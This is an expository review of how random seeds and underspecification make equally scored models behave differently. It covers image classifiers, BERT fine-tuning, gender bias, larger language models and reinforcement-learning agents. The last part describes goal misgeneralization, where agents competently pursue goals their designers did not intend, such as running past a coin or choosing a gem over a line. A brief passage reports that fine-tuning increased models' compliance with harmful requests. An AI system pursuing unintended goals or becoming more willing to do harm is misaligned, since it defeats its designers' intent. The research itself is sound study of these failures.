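If one run scores higher than another, it may be the better model or may just have been lucky with the test questions. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, Jordan (2023) separated these explanations by training image classifiers 60,000 times with different seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Fully trained networks averaged 94.4% accuracy on the 10,000 test images, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points.

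Jordan split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their advantage was almost entirely luck.

This happens because a network's mistakes are nearly independent of one another. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one difficult picture correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were unrelated, 0.362 × 0.607 = 22.0% of networks would get both right, and in fact 21.8% did. A run's score is then like the total of 10,000 tosses of differently weighted coins. If a fraction εᵢ of runs gets image i wrong, luck alone gives the scores a variance of

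(1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

where n is the number of test images. This gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed one was 0.149. Subtracting the first variance from the second leaves an estimate of the real differences in quality, which Jordan puts at a standard deviation of 0.033 points. For networks that trained for only a sixteenth as long, it was 0.52 points, so the near-equality came with full training.

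Equally good networks can still make different mistakes. Jordan cites earlier work showing that two separately trained classifiers disagree about as often as each is wrong, which here would be on roughly one picture in 18. Real differences in accuracy were also larger on unfamiliar inputs. Among 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, these differences had an estimated standard deviation of 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 points on sketches.

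Jordan applied the same analysis to BERT, a Google language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Starting from one pre-trained copy of each of BERT's two sizes, Base and Large, Jordan ran fine-tuning (a short further training for a specific task) 1,000 times. The task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Model | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated real standard deviation |
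|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-Large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

Real differences between runs account for only about 7% of the variance for BERT-Base, but about 86% for BERT-Large. Trying several seeds and keeping the best would therefore help only with the larger model. Researchers cited by Jordan attribute the scatter in BERT-Large to unstable training and suggest gentler settings to reduce it. So larger models are not necessarily more consistent, and the training settings also matter.

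### Gender bias in 25 BERTs

Runs with similar accuracy can also differ in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pre-trained BERT-Base 25 times, varying the starting weights and the order of the data. They then used each copy in a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to, and tested these systems on sentences about 60 occupations.

Accuracy was steady across the 25 copies, at 62.6% with a margin of 1.2 points. The researchers also measured bias, as the correlation between the system's tendency to link an occupation with one gender and the actual proportions of men and women in that job in the United States. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the pre-training seed. They trained the pronoun system five times on top of each BERT, and this second source of chance explained only part of the variation. (Fine-tuned BERTs with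 equal held-out scores can also differ widely off-distribution.)

Sellam and colleagues reduced the bias by training each BERT for another 50,000 steps on text in which they had randomly swapped "he" and "she". The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26 and the range narrowed to 0.0–0.4, with almost no change in accuracy. As in the two-feature example, the new data broke a link present in the original data.

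Some of the variation may come from the test. Van der Wal and colleagues found large differences between seeds on gender-bias tests, which they attributed to small and poorly made tests rather than real differences in bias. Sixty occupations is a small sample, and a BERT that looks unbiased on these might look biased on another 60. The MultiBERTs statistics support this concern. When Sellam and colleagues compared extra training on swapped text with pre-training on it from the start, the difference in bias was significant if they treated the 60 occupations as fixed (p = 0.005), but not if they also allowed for chance in the choice of occupations (p = 0.13). Splitting the occupations in half, as Jordan did with the pictures, would help show how much of the range is real.

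### The limit of scale

Repeated runs become rare as models grow. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, the models averaged 70.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. On COPA, which has only 100 questions, the standard deviation was 2.2 points. But each model trained on only 210 billion tokens and still did no better than guessing on MMLU, so they are poor stand-ins for the best current models.

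Between 1 and 3 billion parameters, how much runs differ also depends on the test. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight runs at 1.3 billion parameters, even with the data order fixed, although HellaSwag scores were fairly stable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average scores of three runs at 3 billion parameters differed by at most 0.5 points, but their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points.

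Cost is the main obstacle to repeating pre-training runs. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls seed variation too expensive to measure in large models and proposes using the fluctuation between a run's last few checkpoints instead. This method requires little extra compute and helps judge whether a small gain is noise, but it can't show whether another seed would have led to a different model. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares models that differ only in their seed, using the existing Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi families and a new family of character-level models. Its other comparisons include models that also differ in their training data, recipe or architecture.

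No developer has published a set of repeated full-scale runs of a frontier model, so any claim about how much they would differ is an extrapolation. The Pythia results suggest that such runs would agree more closely than runs of small models do, because larger models reconverged faster and learned simple skills more reliably. But Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a model learns a skill reliably only when it is well above the minimum size for that skill. A frontier model may be barely large enough for some harder skills, and whether it learns them could still depend on the seed. Even ten runs would probably miss an outcome that occurs in one run out of a hundred.

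## Equal test scores, different behaviour on new data

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pre-training, so researchers can fine-tune one model a hundred times and compare the copies. Several such experiments have looked for underspecification, as in the earlier example of two features that always agree.

### A set of equally good predictors

D'Amour and colleagues define underspecification in terms of risk. A predictor f takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label. Its risk on the training distribution P is its average error there:

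R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here ℓ is the penalty for predicting f(X) when the true label is Y, and E is the average over examples drawn from P. Engineers estimate the risk with held-out examples. Let F be the set of predictors the architecture can express, and let F* be the set of predictors in F that the pipeline could return and whose risk is close to the lowest. The pipeline is underspecified if F* contains many different predictors. This is a problem when predictors in F* behave differently on some distribution other than P, because selecting only for low risk does not determine which of them the pipeline returns.

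The problem doesn't require a neural network. In a standard model of an epidemic, each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days. Early on, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts reveal only that difference. The pairs β = 0.3, D = 10 and β = 0.7, D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 and fit the early data equally well. But the share of the population infected at the peak is

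1 − (1 + ln βD) / βD

which is 30% for the first pair and 4.5% for the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this kind of model to simulated early data, the initial guess for D determined which forecast they got.

Other failures come from the data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink did help to predict cancer in those photographs, so any predictor with the lowest possible risk had to use it. In an underspecified pipeline, by contrast, F* may well contain a good predictor that the pipeline happens not to return.

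Every retrained copy would share the ink failure, so if equally accurate copies fail in different ways, that suggests underspecification. Underspecification is still possible when all the copies fail in the same way, because a better model may have fitted the data equally well. In the two-feature example, weight decay gave every seed the same weights, although other weights fitted the data just as well.

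### Three kinds of stress test

A stress test is an evaluation designed to reveal behaviour that the held-out score does not constrain. D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds:

- Stratified tests divide an ordinary test set into groups and compare accuracy between them, for example between patients with different skin types.
- Shifted tests draw inputs from a new distribution, such as photographs with simulated snow or scans from an unfamiliar camera.
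- Contrastive tests change one detail of an input and check how the output responds. For example, a language model might rate how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking".

For their vision case, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with different seeds. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Luck with individual pictures can't explain the larger spread, because the coin-toss formula that Jordan used would give at most about 0.2 points for 50,000 test images. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

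D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one. AUC varied more between copies on the new camera than on the ordinary test set, and the smaller number of images from the new camera (287 against 3,712) was unlikely to account for the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable risk estimates for the four familiar cameras, but the reliability of their estimates clearly differed for the fifth.

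They also examined a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. Copies of the model differed in how much they relied on the time of day and on which blood tests doctors had ordered, both of which partly reflect hospital routine. A version trained without the time stamps predicted just as well on ordinary held-out records, so the model didn't need the time of day to do well on them.

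With small medical datasets, changing the random seed can even shift the ordinary test score enough to make the worse method look better. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) collected standard deviations across seeds of 0.002 to 0.024 from earlier imaging studies, on scores that run from 0 to 1. If two methods each have a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of √(0.01² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.014, however large the test set. A lead of 0.01 would then point to the wrong method about 24% of the time.

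### A hundred copies of BERT

The clearest demonstration with language comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT-Base 100 times on MNLI, starting each run from the same pre-trained copy. MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, and the task is to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" implies "She turned to him". The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

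All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI pairs. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and all were wrong on 526.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect models that rely on shortcuts. In MNLI, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it, so a model can do well by answering "implied" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second, in any order. In the pairs below, the first sentence contains all the words of the second but does not imply it.

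| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest and highest accuracy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0–66% | 19% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4–76% | 41% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12–72% | 45% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0–4% | 1% |

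The first row shows the simplest case, a swap of subject and object, where accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. Random guessing between "implied" and "not implied" would score 50%. A copy that scored 0% applied the shortcut every time. Even the best copies, which avoided the shortcut more often, did not handle the swap reliably.

In the last row, all 100 copies failed almost completely, so changing the fine-tuning seed did not remove the failure. The cause could be the MNLI data, the pre-trained BERT that all the copies shared, or the fine-tuning procedure.

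The ordinary data contained some evidence of the shortcut. In one held-out MNLI pair, the first sentence says a man left one horse behind and borrowed another, and the second swaps the horses' names. All 100 copies got this pair wrong. Such pairs are presumably too rare in MNLI for mistakes on them to lower a model's score much.

McCoy and colleagues suspected that the copies would vary even more if the pre-training differed too. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained the larger BERT-Large five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. The 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the ordinary test. Their HANS scores depended on both the pre-training seed and the fine-tuning seed. The rank correlation between HANS scores and ordinary scores was only 0.07, so choosing the model with the best ordinary score would have gained almost nothing on HANS.

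### Separate basins

The error of a network can be pictured as the height of a landscape, with each position standing for one list of weights. Training moves downhill in this landscape, and two runs may end in the same basin or in different ones. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined where McCoy and colleagues' BERTs had ended up. For two copies with weights θ_A and θ_B, they measured the error L along the straight line between them:

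θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α from 0 to 1

The barrier between the copies is the largest value along this line of

L(θ_α) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)]

If the barrier is close to zero, the copies lie in one basin.

Juneja and colleagues compared the five copies that best resisted the word-overlap shortcut with the five that resisted it least. Lines between copies in the same group had almost no barriers, while lines between copies in different groups had high ones. They then sorted the copies into two clusters using a related measure, the highest barrier on any stretch of the line. Models in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treated a sentence as an unordered bag of words. They computed the measure using only ordinary MNLI data, but it predicted performance on HANS.

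Classifiers trained to recognise duplicate questions also formed two clusters, which differed in how they handled rearranged words. Models near the centre of the cluster that relied on word overlap moved deeper into it as training went on, so longer training would probably not have moved them out.

A barrier alone does not prove that two networks compute different functions. The two weight lists for "exclusive or" that differed only in the order of their hidden units give identical outputs, but the network halfway between them computes −ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − ½), which gives −½ for the input (1, 0) instead of the correct 1. Networks that compute different functions can also have no barrier between them. In the two-feature example, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) give opposite answers when the features conflict, but every pair of weights on the line between them fits the training data. The BERT basins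 are informative because they correspond to behaviour on HANS.

The groups also differ internally. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, joined the early layers of one BERT to the later layers of another with no stitching layer between them. Joining them at a point in roughly the first three-quarters of the network hardly affected accuracy on MNLI. At later points, accuracy dropped clearly when the two parts came from different groups, but not when they came from the same group. A trained stitching layer can relabel unrelated clusters, and this method avoids that problem. Because the parts worked together without such a layer, the copies had probably not reordered their units, as expected when they all start from the same pre-trained weights.

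The basins are only partly separate. Copies near the edge of one cluster behaved a little like those in the other. Curved paths of low error also generally connect trained networks, even where the straight line between them crosses a barrier. The clusters differed somewhat in their ordinary MNLI scores as well.

### What a chosen test can prove

HANS's designers chose its sentences because a particular shortcut fails on them. McCoy and colleagues also focused on the most variable of its six categories, while accuracy in the other five was fairly consistent. The 0–66% range is therefore a poor estimate of how differently the models behave in general. The 93.1% agreement on ordinary pairs is a better guide to what most users would notice.

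The objection is weaker against the retina result, because hospitals do buy new cameras. Another problem with it is that any fixed test may miss differences between networks. D'Amour and colleagues analysed very wide networks with a random first layer and a trained output layer. For any such network, they could find a small shift of the inputs that roughly tripled its error but hardly affected another network with the same risk. A stress test built around the second network would not reveal this weakness in the first. Among the fine-tuned BERT-Large models, scores on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated, so passing one was little evidence that a model would pass the others.

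Changing the seed also explores only a small part of F*. D'Amour and colleagues expect that varying other arbitrary choices, such as the size of each weight change, would reveal a much larger set of predictors, as might methods that deliberately search for different ones. The spread across seeds is a lower limit on how much predictors with equal test scores can differ, though a single stress test may exaggerate how much those differences matter in practice.

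### Seeds in larger language models

BERT-Base has about 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have fine-tuned much larger models, though usually with only three to five seeds.

One of the largest is Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, which describes fine-tuning the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration with three seeds:

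| | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on Greek reasoning tests | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
| Logic score | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| Answers without the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |

The gap of 7.7 points was larger than the effect of any data or recipe change they had measured in single runs. Part of the gap may reflect answer format rather than reasoning quality, because the low-scoring run often left out the requested final line. Other properties hardly differed between runs. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. The seed had little room to affect the language, because every reasoning example in the training data was in Greek. Three runs are too few to tell whether one run in three fails or one in twenty. Unlike in the BERT experiment, the weak run here can be identified from its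 ordinary score.

The effect of fine-tuning on safety is also only partly stable across seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. Fine-tuning made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests in every case, but the size of the increase varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed.

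Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B with three seeds each. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than MMLU scores did, and some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. But averaging over the seeds recovered much of the bias pattern in the developers' own fine-tuned versions.

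Itzhak and colleagues then swapped the two models' fine-tuning datasets. The resulting models resembled others with the same pre-trained base more than others with the same fine-tuning data. Both groupings were loose. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping by pre-trained base scored 0.10 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.03. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pre-training data, so the comparison can't show which aspect of the base matters. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights, which may have kept the models closer to their starting points.

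When fine-tuning is repeated with different seeds, individual answers vary more than average scores, as they do with repeated pre-training. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds per task. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85% and varied by about 0.2 points, but pairs of models disagreed on 5% of the questions. On a task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts, accuracy varied by about 3 points and pairs disagreed on 21% of the items.

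### Whether broader pre-training narrows the spread

If Huh and colleagues are right that more tasks leave fewer workable solutions, broad pre-training should make separate copies more alike. D'Amour and colleagues' vision experiment partly tests this. Besides the 50 ResNet-50 models, it included 30 fine-tuned copies of Big Transfer (BiT), a larger classifier pre-trained on about 300 million images. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. ObjectNet is a set of photos of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

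| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

BiT was far more accurate than the ResNets on every test, but its spread in scores was narrower only for pixelated images. For low contrast and ObjectNet, it was more than twice as wide as the ResNets' spread. Low accuracy may have limited the ResNets' spread on some tests, since models that fail on nearly everything can't differ much in their scores. On individual ObjectNet images, the BiT models agreed more often. Two ResNets gave different labels to 51% of the images, compared with 25% for two BiT models, a steeper fall than the fall in errors. However, all the BiT copies started from one pre-trained network, while each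 ResNet started from scratch. That should have made the BiT models more alike whatever the breadth of their data.

Varying the pre-training seed removes this advantage. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) varied the seed across 278 small transformers trained on an artificial world of 5,175 cities. The networks learned from statements such as the distance between two cities, without a map, and their final pre-training errors were within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network to calculate the angle between two lines connecting cities. In each fine-tuning example, the cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them, while the off-distribution test mixed the two groups.

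On familiar combinations, the median accuracy was 89%. On mixed ones, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and 216 of the 278 networks did no better than the level the researchers counted as failure. Choosing the networks with the lowest pre-training error would not have helped, because only two of the 27 with the lowest error were among the 15 that generalised well. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the networks with 14 seeds each, the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pre-training seed, except for borderline networks.

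The researchers traced the difference to the networks' representations. When they trained two poor networks to match a good network's internal activations, and continued this matching during fine-tuning, accuracy on mixed groups rose to 28% and 27%. Training the poor networks to match the good network's outputs instead left their accuracy at about 7%, even though their predictions became more similar to the good network's.

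The effect also appears in real language models, though less dramatically. Yang and Park took the ten Pythia runs at each of two sizes, taught them facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across seeds at 160 million parameters, and from 30% to 54% at 410 million. The larger models did better on average but varied more. Fehlauer and colleagues, however, found that larger Pythia models end up closer together in their predictions of ordinary text. Both sizes in Yang and Park's experiment learned from the same text, so the comparison varies model size but not the breadth of the training data.

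A clean test of the effect of broad pre-training data would hold the architecture fixed, pre-train several seeds on narrow data and several on broad data, fine-tune them all identically, and compare how much the runs in each group differ on new data. None of these experiments did that. They give good reason to expect that broad pre-training raises average performance off-distribution, but little reason to expect that it makes separate runs behave more alike. McCoy and colleagues made the more targeted suggestion of using training sets that cover more kinds of sentence, so that a model that ignores word order no longer scores well.

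## Reinforcement-learning agents that pursue different goals after the same training

The classifiers in the last section learned from fixed sets of examples. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to it. The agent's behaviour determines what it learns from next, so a small early difference between two runs can grow.

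### How chance choices reinforce themselves

Suppose an agent must leave a room by one of two exits, and either exit earns a reward of 1. Its policy, meaning the rule by which it chooses actions in each situation, consists of a single number θ. It takes the left exit with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

A basic learning method adds 1 − p to θ after each rewarded trip through the left exit and subtracts p after each trip through the right one. If θ starts at 0, the agent is at first equally likely to take either exit. One trip to the left raises p to 0.62. A second would raise it to 0.71, while a trip to the right would lower it to 0.47.

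The average change in θ is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0, so nothing pulls the policy back towards an even split. The typical size of a change, √(p(1 − p)), shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, so a policy that has drifted towards one exit tends to stay there for a long time. Two runs with different random seeds can therefore settle on different exits and earn the same reward. Many practical methods subtract the average reward first, which would stop the drift here, but random noise in the rewards would restart it. In supervised learning, by contrast, if half the examples show the left exit, that share stays the same whatever the network learns.

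Reinforcement learning can similarly amplify small differences between language models. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pre-trained small models on mathematical solutions written in several formats, then rewarded them for correct answers. One model began by writing 62% of its solutions in one format and 28% in another. Within one pass through the training questions, it had switched almost entirely to the second. Another model, pre-trained on twice as much data in the first format, started with a similar mixture but switched almost entirely to the first, although its solutions in the second had been more accurate. This experiment varied the pre-training data, not the seed.

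### Differences in skill and differences in goal

Researchers have known for years that agents' scores depend on the random seed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs with identical settings on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Splitting the runs into two groups of five produced average learning curves so different that they looked like the results of different methods (p = 0.0016). These are differences in skill, which are visible in the scores.

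Agents that score equally well can also pursue different goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. They distinguished this from capability failures, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random.

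To make the distinction precise, they compared two explanations of an agent's path τ through an environment. Either the agent is pursuing some reward function R, or it is following some rule d that serves no goal:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the weight given to each reward function or rule before seeing the path. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment but the first explanation fits its path better. In a small grid world, this calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent that walked to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for an agent that got lost after its starting point changed. The calculation is infeasible in large environments, so the experiments below infer goals from simpler tests.

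### Coins and mazes

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels. A simple program that kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.5%. The agent's skill at avoiding obstacles could easily explain the difference, so there is little evidence that it was aiming for the coin.

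Even two parts of one agent can learn different substitutes for the intended goal. Besides its policy, the CoinRun agent had a critic, which estimated future reward and guided the policy's training. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the policy moved the agent through the wall in all 114 cases where the agent reached it. Apparently, the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the policy had learned to move right.

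In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 tests. Agents trained with several random seeds behaved similarly, which suggested that these agents generally follow colour rather than shape.

### A hundred agents trained to reach a yellow line

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause. They noticed that shrinking the game's pictures to the agent's input size had erased the line in about half the mazes and the gem in about a fifth. So they built a simpler version with small mazes, pure colours and clearly visible shapes. Training an agent took 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, so they could repeat it 100 times with different seeds, which set the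 starting weights and the training mazes.

Every agent ran through the same 1,000 new mazes, each containing two objects. Skill was measured by the average number of steps an agent took to reach either object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. Preference was measured by how often the agent reached a given object first. An agent heading for a line accidentally stepped on a second, invisible object about 20% of the time, so 80% counted as a full preference.

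They found the explanation in how computers store colour. The network receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one for each colour channel.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |

During training, the yellow line is equally bright in the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find it through either. This is the same kind of underspecification as in the example of two features that always agree. The tests pair a yellow gem with a red or green line, which is bright in only one channel. An agent that relies on green can't detect a red line, so it goes to the gem. When the line is green, the agent can detect both objects, and the line also has the familiar shape. An agent that relies on red can detect the gem but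 not the green line.

Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem, while several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem. Most kept their skill in both tests, so the seed had changed which object they pursued without affecting their ability to reach it. The red and green tests probably gave different results because the background pictures weren't equally bright in all color channels. With 100 new agents and black backgrounds, the two tests gave much more similar results. Given a choice between a red and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference.

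If the channel explains the behaviour, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer the yellow gem to a red line. They did, but the first preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second. One agent preferred green lines to red lines and red lines to yellow gems, which suggests that it had also learned something about shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. Because only one channel was useful in this task, they expected the agents to behave alike. These agents also split roughly evenly when offered a yellow line and a red gem, which doesn't fit the channel explanation, and the researchers could not explain why.

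These agents might be better described as differing in perception rather than in goals, because an agent that can't detect a red line isn't rejecting it. A designer who wants the agent to reach lines still has the same practical problem, because two agents with equal training scores go to different objects.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is bright in all three channels, and gave each agent 11 different choices. Agent-439 was the only highly skilled agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The gem matched the training object in all three channels, while the line matched it in shape and two channels. The researchers searched 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual, so they were likely to find some agent that was unique in some way. But they measured each preference over 1,000 mazes, so a strong preference is unlikely to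 be due to luck in the tests.

### Predicting goals from training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, varied the training pipeline instead of the seed. They trained 12 agents to reach one kind of object in a maze, such as a red cross, and 96 more to reach one kind and then another. They then offered all 108 agents every pair from a set of 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had been trained to reach. Each of the 276 pairs had its own test environment with 100 mazes.

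Nothing in the training required consistent choices between unfamiliar objects. To see whether the choices were consistent anyway, Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent, using the Elo system from chess:

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If A scores 200 points more than B, the agent should choose A 76% of the time. If B also scores 200 points more than C, it should choose A over C 91% of the time. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would not fit any set of scores. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs, and the scores then predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure covers a larger set of almost 300 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

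Agents kept goals they had learned early in training. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds at the end. Earlier training could also limit what an agent learned later. An agent that learned to reach another red object before training on red crosses came to value the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on red crosses.

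Brown and Young's method for predicting preferences, called latent policy gradients, reproduces both effects. It gives each colour and shape a value, and an object's total value v is the sum of the values of its features. The predicted probability of reaching an object alone in a maze is σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). For each stage of training, the method adjusts the feature values to increase

J = σ(v) + τ · h(σ(v))

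Here v is the value of the training goal, h is entropy, which is largest when the probability is ½, and τ sets the weight on entropy. The slope of J is proportional to 1 − τv, so the adjustment stops when v reaches 1/τ.

Suppose this target is 1, all values start at 0, and colour and shape learn equally fast. Training on red diamonds gives "red" and "diamond" 0.5 each. A red cross then has a value of 0.5, so training on red crosses adds only another 0.5, shared between "red" and "cross".

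| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it, and the cross gains less because the colour is already valuable. In the full model, features are learned at different speeds and can affect one another.

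Shape usually outweighed colour in these experiments. The fitted learning strength was 8.9 for crosses and 6.1 for pluses and rings, but 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black, which was also the colour of the walls. Diamonds were an exception at 3.5, and an agent trained on red diamonds preferred red objects to diamonds. Langosco and colleagues had found that colour outweighed shape, possibly because objects in their mazes often shrank to a few pixels, which made shapes hard to distinguish. The two studies also used different networks, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

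Using only an agent's training history, the method predicted which object the agent preferred in 87.7% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. The figure was 79.0% when the calculation ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither object. On the first measure, a version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.3%, and one that used both stages but ignored their order scored 87.1%. The set of past goals therefore mattered a good deal, but their order added little overall. These figures come from the data used to fit the method, but its error was almost as low on training histories left out of the fit.

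Brown and Young ran each training pipeline with only one seed, so the experiment can't directly measure how much the seed matters, but the accuracy of the predictions limits how much it could. If changing the seed had changed most preferences, no method based on training history alone could have predicted them this accurately. This needn't conflict with the yellow-line result, where two channels carried the same information about the goal, so chance could determine which one the agent followed. In Brown and Young's mazes, the network learned some features much faster than others, so the choice of goal objects probably determined most preferences.

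### Training situations that separate the goals

The most direct remedy is to include training situations in which the intended goal and its substitutes require different actions. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The levels already differed in layout and obstacles, but that variety had not been enough. Varying the reward's location only slightly can also fail. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, and agents kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

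Ordinary training may not correct the goal if informative levels are rare. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 per maze and always goes to the corner. If the cheese is somewhere else in 1% of mazes, the agent loses at most 0.01 on average, which gives training little to improve. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proposed training on regret, the gap between the reward that a policy π earns in a level m and the best possible reward there:

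G(π; m) = max_π′ V(π′; m) − V(π; m)

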